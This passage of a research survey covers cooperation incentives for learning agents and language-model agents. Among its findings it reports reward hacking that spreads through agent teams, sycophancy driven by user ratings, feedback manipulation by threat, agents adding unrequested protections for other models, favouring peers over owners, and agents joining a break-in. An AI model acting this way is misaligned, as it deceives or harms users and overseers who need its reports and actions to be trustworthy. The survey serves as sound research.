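### Reciprocity as a defence

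An agent is harder to exploit if it stops helping those who take advantage of it. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* describes agents called Reciprocators, which learn to return help and harm through their ordinary actions instead of payments. A Reciprocator measures influence as the difference between the expected reward after an agent's action and the average over the actions that agent might have taken. It keeps a running balance:

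new balance = old balance + (co-player's influence on it) − (its influence on the co-player).

The agent's training reward is its game reward plus a reciprocal reward, which is the previous balance multiplied by the agent's current influence on the co-player. The agent therefore earns a bonus for helping the co-player when the balance is positive and for harming it when the balance is negative.

Suppose both agents cooperate half the time in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Ignoring effects on later rounds, cooperating has an influence of 1.5 on the other agent, and defecting −1.5. If the Reciprocator cooperates and its co-player defects, the balance falls from 0 to −3. In the next round, defecting earns the Reciprocator a reciprocal reward of 4.5, while cooperating earns it −4.5. Once it has retaliated enough to return the balance to zero, defecting no longer earns it a reciprocal reward.

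The researchers tested Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The tests included two methods designed to steer a co-player's learning. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues proposed, calculates how the co-player will update its policy. MFOS instead learns by playing against the co-player over many training runs. Each cell gives the average reward of the agent in the column heading, followed by its co-player's.

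| Co-player | Independent learner | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.03, −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.52, −1.30 | −1.05, −1.08 |
| MFOS | −1.88, −0.65 | −1.06, −0.98 |

MFOS exploited an independent learner heavily but gained only a slight advantage over the Reciprocator. The Reciprocator also led an independent learner to cooperate, even though that learner had no prosocial reward.

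The protection can weaken once cooperation becomes routine. The Reciprocator measures a co-player's influence by comparing each action with what it expects, so the measured influence falls towards zero as the co-player becomes predictable. In one typical run against an independent learner, the Reciprocator then began to defect. The learner responded by defecting more often, which restored the reciprocal reward and brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation. Kong and colleagues' empathy-based gifts have a similar weakness because they reward only unexpected help. The Reciprocator's developers also chose the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand and did not test Reciprocators against agents that offer payments.

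### Payments that adapt to the game

Agents can learn how much of one another's rewards to share, instead of learning a separate payment for each action. In *D3C* (2020), every agent starts with a weight of 0.99 on its own loss and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other agents' losses. The agents then adjust these weights to reduce a local estimate of the price of anarchy. Their average loss was lower than that of selfish agents in five games, including a traffic network with four agents and a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten.

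Willis and colleagues point out that *D3C* balances the group's losses against the amount of sharing, so it may not reach the best outcome. They add that even if every equilibrium is optimal, agents may still fail to coordinate on one.

Payments may also stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. If every reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes ten times as large, an agent gains 10 by defecting, and a payment of 2 is too small to prevent it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method whose payments scale with the rewards. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds this difference to its training reward, and the neighbour subtracts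 it from its own. If an agent has several neighbours, it uses the lowest difference.

Suppose one agent repeatedly defects against a cooperator. The defector reports 4, the cooperator's average is 0, and the difference is −4. The defector's training reward becomes 0 and the cooperator's becomes 4. Rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and 1, so cooperation is now dominant. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change this.

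With these training rewards, each agent receives what its co-player earned in the game. DRIVE therefore has the same effect here as reward exchange with s = 0, where agents keep none of their own reward. This can produce too much cooperation. If an agent earned 10 instead of 4 by exploiting a cooperator, DRIVE would still make both agents cooperate, for a total of 6, even though one cooperator and one defector would earn a total of 10.

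Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. During training, they gradually raised the rewards to five times their original size, lowered them to about 2%, raised them in steps, or made them rise and fall. DRIVE maintained cooperation in all four cases, apart from brief dips when the rewards were close to zero. LIO performed well under every change in the four-agent coin game but much worse in the other games. When the rewards were constant, a method with fixed payments of 1 did about as well as DRIVE in the larger games, but its performance usually deteriorated when the rewards changed.

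The comparison was less fair to inequity aversion. Its penalty for being ahead had a weight of 0.05, but in the researchers' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if this weight is at least 1/3.

DRIVE also relies on honest reports. In the example above, a defector that earned 4 but reported 0 would receive a difference of 0 and keep its full reward. Altmann and colleagues warn that false replies could also penalise agents that have done nothing wrong.

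### Contracts that everyone must accept

A contract can stop the payer from going back on a payment, because the agents agree on the payments before play begins. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a negotiation stage to the game, in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the payments apply for the whole game. Otherwise, the agents play without a contract. Agents under a contract may still choose any action, but the contract changes their rewards. It can also include a payment for signing.

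Their main theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each agent's strategy is a best response from every state onwards, so agents can't rely on threats that they would not carry out. The theorem states that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the sum of the agents' game rewards. It makes these assumptions:

- All agents can see the full state of the game.
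- A single agent, chosen in advance, makes one offer, and any other agent can veto it.
- Payments add up to zero, and an accepted contract is binding.
- The proposer can choose any contract whose payments depend on the state and everyone's actions, with payments of up to R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward or loss in one step and γ is the discount factor.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this works. Each agent gets 1 without a contract, so the other agent will reject any contract that gives it less. The proposer can therefore get at most the total reward minus 1, so it does best with mutual cooperation, which gives the largest total, 6. It could propose that any defector transfers 2 to its partner, and that the other agent transfers 2 to the proposer for signing. Both would then cooperate, leaving the proposer with 5 and the other agent with 1.

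The proposer thus gets the whole gain from cooperation, and the other agent is no better off than without the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues consider this harmless in a robot fleet with one owner but unfair in other settings. Limiting the payments could make the result fairer, but the agents might then fail to reach the best outcome.

In the experiments in *Get It in Writing*, the researchers wrote most of the contract and let agents choose only one number. In Clean Up, this was the payment for removing a piece of waste, and in Harvest it was the fine for eating an apple with few other apples nearby. The researchers therefore had to know in advance which behaviour to reward or punish. The paper also includes a traffic game in which an ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and can pay slower cars to let it pass.

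Standard training with contracts worked well in the simpler games but less well in Clean Up with four or eight agents. The researchers attribute this to agents judging contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. In an improved method called MOCA, agents spend the first nine tenths of training playing under randomly chosen contracts. The researchers then freeze this behaviour and train the agents to propose and accept contracts.

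In Clean Up, Harvest and the traffic game, MOCA at least matched a single controller trained on the total reward in every test except Harvest with two agents. In that test, the map was large enough that the agents hardly affected each other and did best with separate training. These tests relaxed the requirement that everyone agree to a contract. While agents learned to negotiate, only two randomly selected agents, apart from the proposer, decided on each contract, so five agents in a group of eight had no say.

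### Side payments without a veto

The economists Jackson and Wilkie (2005) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. In their model, all players make binding promises to pay one another for particular actions before playing the game. They showed that the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone has full information and making promises costs nothing.

The problem appears in a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 4. Agent 1 can promise agent 2 a payment of 1.1 for cooperating, and then defect. Agent 2 gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and agent 1 earns 3.9 after the payment. Agent 1 can do this whatever agent 2 has promised, because it can also promise to return every payment it receives.

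Agent 2 has the same option. Mutual cooperation yields a total of only 6, so at least one agent gets 3 or less and could do better by changing its promises. Therefore, no fixed pair of promises that leads to mutual cooperation is stable. With the original payoff of 4, the same strategy would earn an agent only 2.9, and mutual cooperation can be stable if each agent promises the other exactly 1.

The two results differ because the models have different rules for making offers. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, every player can make promises, and no player can veto another's. An agent can therefore use its payments to get a larger share, even if the total falls. In *Get It in Writing*, only one agent makes an offer, and it keeps everything above what the others could get without a contract, so it gains most when the total is largest. In the variant above, the proposer could get 5 from a contract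 that leads to mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to exploit its partner for 3.9.

Christoffersen and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals during the game. An agent may then use one contract to strengthen its position before another agent makes the next offer. This could leave the group worse off, even though every agent can still veto each contract.

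### Who has a reason to sign

An agent's willingness to sign a contract also depends on what it expects to happen without one. Willis and colleagues point out that an agent in Chicken has no reason to share its reward if it expects its co-player to cooperate anyway.

A contract with a signing payment could still work if both agents expected the same outcome without it. For example, if both expected agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate, they would expect payoffs of 4 and 1, so agent 1 would need at least 4 to sign. Mutual cooperation yields 3 each, so agent 2 could pay 1 to agent 1 and keep 2, which is more than the 1 it would get without a contract. But if each agent expects to defect while the other cooperates, both demand 4, and mutual cooperation yields only 6 of the 8 they need in total. The contract theorem excludes such disagreements because agents' expectations about one another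 are correct in an equilibrium. Learning agents may not have reached an equilibrium when they negotiate.

Contracts can also benefit those who sign at the expense of those who don't. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that agree on future actions instead of payments. In one game, three agents each choose one of two actions and share a prize of 1 equally if all choose the same. If one agent chooses differently, it gets nothing, and the other two get 1/2 each. When one agent always takes the same action, the other two can gain by both switching to the alternative, but independent learners usually ended up matching the fixed agent and getting 1/3 each. A contract between the two learners would solve their cooperation problem, but it would not increase the total reward, and the third agent would get nothing.

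### Influencing what another agent learns from people

An agent can also change a co-player's training reward without transferring any reward to it. Some agents learn their reward from human feedback, so another agent can change what they try to do by influencing the person who gives the feedback. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes this problem using a hypothetical game about vaccines.

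Two teams each have a person and an AI agent. Each person values a type 1 vaccine at θ and a type 2 vaccine at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ between the two people. The agents don't know these values. Each person states which type they prefer, and the agents then produce either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

One agent can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the person on the other team gives the feedback it wants. That person does best by giving in. The other team's agent then learns the wrong reward and may work towards the first team's preference instead of its own team's. This is an adversarial failure of the proxy, because the second agent correctly maximises a reward that the first agent has corrupted.

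Ward and colleagues suggest designing agents to assume that people want similar things. An agent can then learn something about what its own team wants from the other person's honest answer, so it has a reason to observe that answer instead of manipulating it. In the vaccine game, this works if the agent assumes that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. To a person who prefers type 1, 90 vaccines of that type are worth 90θ and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the single type is better only if θ is above 5/9, which is 1/18 more than one half. If the two people prefer different types and their values of θ are less than 1/18 apart, neither preference is strong enough to justify making only one type.

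Assuming that people have similar values can also mislead agents. Suppose one person's θ is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1. An agent that made this assumption would conclude from their different answers that both were almost indifferent, and would choose the mixed batch. The first person would value that batch at 50, compared with 81 for 90 vaccines of type 1. Ward and colleagues add that an agent has less reason to observe other people once it is confident about its own reward, and that it may sometimes gain more from manipulation than from anything it could learn. An agent that values honest answers might interrogate people to get as much information as possible.

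## Prosocial training of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of the game. A language model has already learned from text that includes discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it may cooperate before anyone changes its reward. It may also apply what it learns in one game to another. Both effects occur, but they can depend on superficial features of the prompt. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the actions were named Cooperate and Defect, even after the researchers changed the payoffs. When the actions were named Circle and Square, all four models tested played an erratic mixture of the two.

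### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, guarded against this by calling the actions "action1" and "action2". They trained Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in this report. They gave the model the payoffs and both agents' previous moves. Its co-player was either another learning model or a fixed strategy called tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move. The table shows what the model learned against tit-for-tat, over five training runs for each reward.

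| Training reward | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Game reward | Defected |
| −3 for defecting after the co-player cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never defected against a cooperator |
| Sum of both game rewards | Cooperated |
| Game reward, minus 3 for defecting after the co-player cooperated | Cooperated about half the time, but avoided defecting against a cooperator |

The first result is a little surprising, because a patient agent would cooperate with tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns 3 every round, while always defecting earns 4 once and then 1 in each later round. The model's defection suggests that training credited each move mainly with its immediate reward.

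On that basis, the other rewards work as expected. Cooperating always raises the sum of game rewards by 2. With the combined reward in the last row, defecting against a recent cooperator gains 1 from the game but loses 3 from the penalty, while defecting against a recent defector still gains 1, so the best policy is tit-for-tat itself. With the penalty alone, both actions earn 0 against a recent defector, so the reward favors neither, but the model came to prefer cooperating with defectors too during training.

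Tennant and colleagues also trained some models on the game reward first and switched to a moral reward halfway through. These models became more cooperative, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained on the moral reward throughout.

### What carried over to other games

The researchers then tested the models in five games against a co-player that chose at random. One game, Defective Coordination, reverses the usual meaning of the actions. Each agent gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing if their choices differ. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The table gives the pair's expected total per round, calculated from the payoffs.

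| Game | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

The model trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost all the time in every game, including the one where cooperating earns the pair only a quarter of the total possible reward. It had learned which action raised the total in training, but not how to find that action from the payoffs. The rule against defecting on a cooperator carried over better because following it doesn't require the model to compare payoffs.

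Part of this transfer may come from the position of the actions in the prompt. The tests used new labels, "action3" and "action4", but the cooperative action still came first. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels and swapped their meanings, the models kept choosing the labels they had learned, so the model trained on its own game reward looked highly moral and the morally trained models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In a story about cleaning a shared flat, with no numerical payoffs, the models chose more randomly but still leaned in the direction of their training.

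The study also lacks a useful comparison with simply asking the model to behave morally, because without training the model rarely gave a valid answer, even when the prompt described the moral value it should follow.

Later work has tried to teach moral reasoning instead of particular moves. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that a model trained towards utilitarian reasoning scored 0.964 for utilitarian alignment on unfamiliar dilemmas, an improvement of 0.757. But training towards one moral framework suppressed the others, which matters if the people affected disagree about ethics. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), the reward is the game reward plus half of another language model's score for moral reasoning. The score accounts for whether the reasoning supports the action, but the researchers did not check it against human moral judgements, so the method introduces another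 proxy.

Broader training data may produce broader effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes adding a small amount of data on beneficial traits to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. The resulting model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations covered problems such as deception and reward hacking, so the result is good evidence that beneficial behaviour can generalise, but it provides little evidence about cooperation with other agents.

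Cooperation in a single decision can be a poor guide to cooperation in repeated play. *Coopshift* (2026) compares models trained on demonstrations with versions further trained on preferences and rewards. In three games, including a public goods game, the further-trained versions cooperated more in one-off decisions but less when the game was repeated. In the Volunteer game, their advantage fell by about 10 percentage points, and it fell in all seven model families tested.

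### Cooperating with agents that don't

Language models trained on their own rewards can lose whatever cooperation they started with. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in three games, and all of them drifted towards greedy play.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand but 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then claim coins. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. The pair does best by honestly revealing their hands and giving every coin to the agent that values them more. Each agent then averages 50 per round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim all ten coins.

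The researchers trained one set of agents on their own reward and another on the sum of both agents' rewards. They trained a third set with Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the learning signal. This term reinforces actions that help the co-player when the agent has recently done better than usual, and actions that harm the co-player when the agent has done worse. The table gives average rewards over eight training runs.

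| Agent's training | Co-player's training | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of both agents' rewards produced nearly perfect cooperation, but only with a co-player trained the same way. Against a greedy agent, the cooperator earned less than a greedy agent would have. An honest agent that claimed everything with a winning hand and nothing with a losing one would have earned 25 against a co-player that always claimed everything, so the trained cooperators probably claimed too little even when they had the winning hand.

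Sharing less of the reward would not solve this. If both agents know the hands, an agent that claims everything instead of cooperating gains 2.5 per round and reduces its co-player's reward by 25. The earlier formula for reward exchange gives a self-interest level of 25/27.5, so cooperation is dominant even if each agent keeps 90% of its reward. But when cooperation is dominant, an agent also cooperates with defectors. If the co-player's owner has not agreed to share, the training reward includes a transfer that never takes place.

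Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy co-players. Against such a co-player, they earned only 1.3 less than a greedy agent would have. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which hand wins. Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable, though. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family failed.

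### Changing one payoff

An agent that can influence a co-player's learning can also bring about cooperation if that serves its objective. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trained one copy of Gemma 2, the shaper, over several episodes at a time, while the co-player updated its policy after each episode. The shaper could therefore learn how its behaviour affected what the co-player learned. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper used what it learned to exploit the co-player, earning 3.96 per round while the co-player earned 0.10.

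The researchers then raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged. All five runs ended in mutual cooperation, with average training rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its co-player. Without shaping, agents with these payoffs still ended up defecting. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both game rewards, but found that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects.

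| Outcome for the shaper | Game reward | With the bonus | Sum of game rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the co-player cooperates | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both altered rewards are highest for the shaper under mutual cooperation, but they create different incentives when the co-player defects. With the bonus, the shaper gets 1 for defecting in return and 0 for cooperating, so it has a reason to retaliate, and the co-player can learn that it does worse by defecting. With the sum, retaliating lowers the shaper's reward from 4 to 2. A sufficiently far-sighted shaper might accept that loss to change its co-player's behaviour, but the immediate incentive is to cooperate. A prosocial reward that counts the co-player's gains in full therefore also discourages the agent from punishing exploitation.

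The bonus worked in a small game where the researchers knew which outcome was best and could reward it directly. They tested it with one small model choosing between two actions, so the bonus may not work as well when agents can negotiate or when good outcomes are harder to identify.

### When the reward comes from pleasing users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

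OpenAI released the update after the model did well on its standard evaluations and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that measured sycophancy. The update contained other changes, so OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Pleasing a user is different from cooperating in the sense used here. An agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up 1 point so that its co-player gets 3. A model that praises a bad investment plan gives up nothing, and the user may lose money by following its advice. The user rates the response before the loss occurs, so the training reward rises while the user's welfare falls. Giving the ratings more weight would make this worse, even though the reward appears to depend on the user's welfare.

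Similar problems can arise between agents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* warns that rewarding agreement may train agents to conform instead of coordinating usefully. Rewarding task completion may encourage an agent to dominate a discussion or conceal its uncertainty.

### A high team score without help

A reward for the team's success can also lead agents to stop helping one another. In the game studied in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, two agents each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, but only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks loses 0.10 and the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. After checking, it can post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

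The researchers used an automated method to optimize the models' instructions for average score. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training tasks, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the new instructions were for each agent to choose the second highest. Two agents that use this shortcut can score 1, whereas two that check for each other can score at most 0.55 on average because of the costs.

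If the pattern held in real use, the shortcut would be a sensible way to save effort. To test the model without the pattern, the researchers kept the new instructions and changed the tasks. Success fell to 12.5% when an option's safety no longer depended on its value, and to 0% when the lowest-valued option was always unsafe. With its original instructions, the model succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time on these tasks.

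To solve this, the researchers trained agents on groups of tasks that look identical but have different unsafe options. No rule based on the visible values can solve every task in a group, and a check earns credit only if it improves the result in all of them. Agents trained this way continued to check and warn each other after the pattern changed. As with the incentive measurements in Overcooked, the designer has to know in advance which kind of help matters.

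### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also work well together in ways that their principal has forbidden. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited cheating to pass that test. An honest agent could still submit a correct program or report the fault.

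When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid found that the gap was explained by one sentence, included only in the teams' instructions, stating that the system accepts code if it passes the tests agents can see.

| Agents | Sentence about acceptance | Share that cheated |
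|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | 7% |
| In teams, first round | Yes | 33% |
| Alone | Yes | 44% |
| In teams, with an empty record | No | 6% |

Being in a team therefore did not cause the first cheating. The sentence described how the system would judge the agents' work, and many agents gave this more weight than the explicit rule.

Once a cheat appeared in the record, working in a team affected whether agents cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A rejection removed the apparent permission to cheat, but the record still showed agents a method that worked.

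In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents cheating reached 30% within a few rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. But every agent in these networks followed the rule on the next problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in Vaid's comparison, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

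Vaid's study shows that agents can spread ways of getting around the principal's instructions through the same exchange of work that makes them productive as a team. It doesn't show that prosocial training causes cheating, because the models were already released, their weights were fixed, and Vaid did not train them on a shared reward.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models by rewarding them for passing an automated check that could be manipulated. They used a stricter check to see which programs really worked. Four open models learned to cheat. The researchers then showed programs written by two of these models, as examples from other tasks, to agents that had not had this training. The table shows how often some of these agents cheated in their own work when given examples from the more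 influential of the two models.

| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The source models were first trained on documents about the testing environment and then with the faulty reward. Models that went through only one of these stages passed on almost no cheating. The differences between recipients are harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that a model was unwilling to cheat or that it did not understand how. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats readily and the Claude model did not, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers.

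On hard problems, the cheating sometimes continued after the agent that started it had left, because each agent learned from the one before. In one chain, the justifications given with the code also became more persuasive. Hu and colleagues found that agents assigning work could favour a cheating agent without cheating themselves, presumably because its programs appeared to pass. Reviewing code before delivery reduced the number of cheats, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

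### Concern for other agents

An agent may also help a co-player to its principal's disadvantage without breaking any rule. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied what they call welfare regard, a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They measured only behaviour consistent with this disposition, since a model may share resources or offer comfort for other reasons. It is uncertain whether language models have any welfare to protect.

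The researchers placed five models in seven settings. In one, an agent needed all of a shared computer's capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline when a second agent arrived and could not start its own work. The first agent could help by giving up places in the queue, but this could delay its assigned work. Grok 4.3 gave up places most often, although the five models differed by only 17 percentage points. In another setting, a subagent received abusive comments on its code, and the researchers measured whether the agent in charge comforted it or reported the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 offered comfort most often. No model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials.

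Averaged over all settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most apparent regard and GPT-5.5 the least, but they also differed greatly in the kind of regard they showed. Claude tended to offer encouragement more than practical help, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated models from their own family better than other models, while Grok treated its own family worse. An agent with such a preference would not be maximising the group's total reward, because it would value the same benefit differently depending on who received it.

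Some models also added protections that their users had not requested. When asked to build experiments that put other models in impossible situations, Claude gave those models a way to leave in 29% of cases. Cassel and colleagues observed no covert sabotage of the research, and Claude often told the user about its concerns. A user can more easily overrule a protection that the agent discloses than one that it adds quietly to give priority to another model.

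*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* measures this kind of priority. In one test, the models knew exactly how much of their own payoff they would lose by checking for another agent. When checking helped the group but reduced the model's own payoff, Fable 5 checked 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 46.3%. Both had answered questions about the payoffs correctly, so they had not simply miscalculated. In their explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. A designer who wanted the highest total payoff would welcome this, but an owner who had told the model to maximise its own payoff would not.

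Helpfulness between agents may also have contributed to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that agents joined the attack partly from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques that might benefit the others. Cassel and colleagues caution that the agents may have regarded the whole group as a single self, in which case concern for one another's welfare may not have been the cause.

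## Whose welfare is summed, and who specifies it

Reward sharing gives agents a reason to increase the sum of their game rewards. The sum is worth increasing only if each agent's reward correctly measures its principal's interests, the rewards are in comparable units, and the sum includes everyone the agents affect. In a game such as Clean Up, these conditions hold by definition, because an apple is worth 1 to whichever agent eats it and the agents affect no one outside the game. When agents act for real people, someone has to decide whose interests count and how to measure them.

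### Units and weights

Suppose two agents can carry out project A, which gives agent 1 a reward of 3 and agent 2 a reward of 0, or project B, which gives them 0 and 4. B has the higher total, by 4 to 3. If agent 1 doubles its reported reward, A's total rises to 6 and exceeds B's, although the projects haven't changed. When an agent trains only on its own reward, doubling that reward doesn't change its behaviour, so its designer can choose any convenient scale. When rewards are summed, however, the scale affects how much weight that agent's interests get.

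Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a common currency that all agents value equally. Their self-interest level stays the same if every reward in the game doubles, but not if only one agent's rewards change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tripling agent 1's rewards lowers the level from 3/4 to 1/2. Agent 1 then gains 3 by defecting, while its co-player still loses only 3, so agent 1 has to give away half of its reward before cooperation is as good as defection.

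Whether an owner benefits from inflating a reward depends on whether the agents actually pay each other. If they train on the sum but make no payments, agent 1's owner gains by doubling its reported reward, because this switches the choice from project B, which gives the owner nothing, to project A, which gives it 3. If each agent must pay the other half of what it reports, the same owner loses by doubling. Under A it would owe half of 6, which is all it earned, whereas under B it would have received 2. These payments give owners a reason to understate their rewards. Agent 2's owner could report 3.1 for project B instead of 4, and the sum would still favour B, but the owner would pay 1.55 instead of 2.

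Scoring each agent relative to its own best and worst results, as Demir and colleagues did, would cancel the effect of doubling a reward. But A and B would then tie, and the sum would no longer reflect any real difference in value between them. Measuring rewards in money keeps that difference but introduces another weighting. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that even a perfectly competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare, with a low weight on people who start with little.

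How much an owner's interests count can also depend on how many agents the owner runs. Du and colleagues describe the average reward as an objective for cooperative agents with different reward functions. If one owner runs two agents and trains each on the owner's full interests, this average counts those interests twice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen that nobody can build a coherent measure of social welfare only from individuals' assessments of their own welfare. People also have to judge collectively which values to pursue, and any judgement will conflict with some people's values.

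### The sum and the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a social arrangement by how well it treats the worst-off. Willis and colleagues consider what happens to their definition of a social dilemma if the lowest reward replaces the sum of rewards. The table gives the sum for three games, with the lowest reward in brackets.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
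|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 (3) | 4 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Stag Hunt | 8 (4) | 3 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Chicken | 6 (3) | 5 (1) | 0 (0) |

Cooperating always increases the sum of rewards, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a defector reduces the lowest reward from 1 to 0. If welfare means the lowest reward, Chicken is still a social dilemma but the other two games are not, because the definition requires cooperation to increase welfare whatever the others do.

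The choice also affects what agents learn. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma were trained to maximize the lower of their two rewards, neither would gain by cooperating with a defector, so mutual defection would be an equilibrium again. This would protect an agent from exploitation, but both could get stuck with a reward of 1 instead of 3.

Judging projects by the lowest reward can also sacrifice a large total. By that measure, a project that gave each agent 1 would beat both A and B, since each of those leaves one agent with nothing. But if the agents can divide B's proceeds equally, they get 2 each, which is best by either measure. Transfers can therefore reconcile the two measures, provided the agents agree on how to divide the total.

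### Dividing the gains

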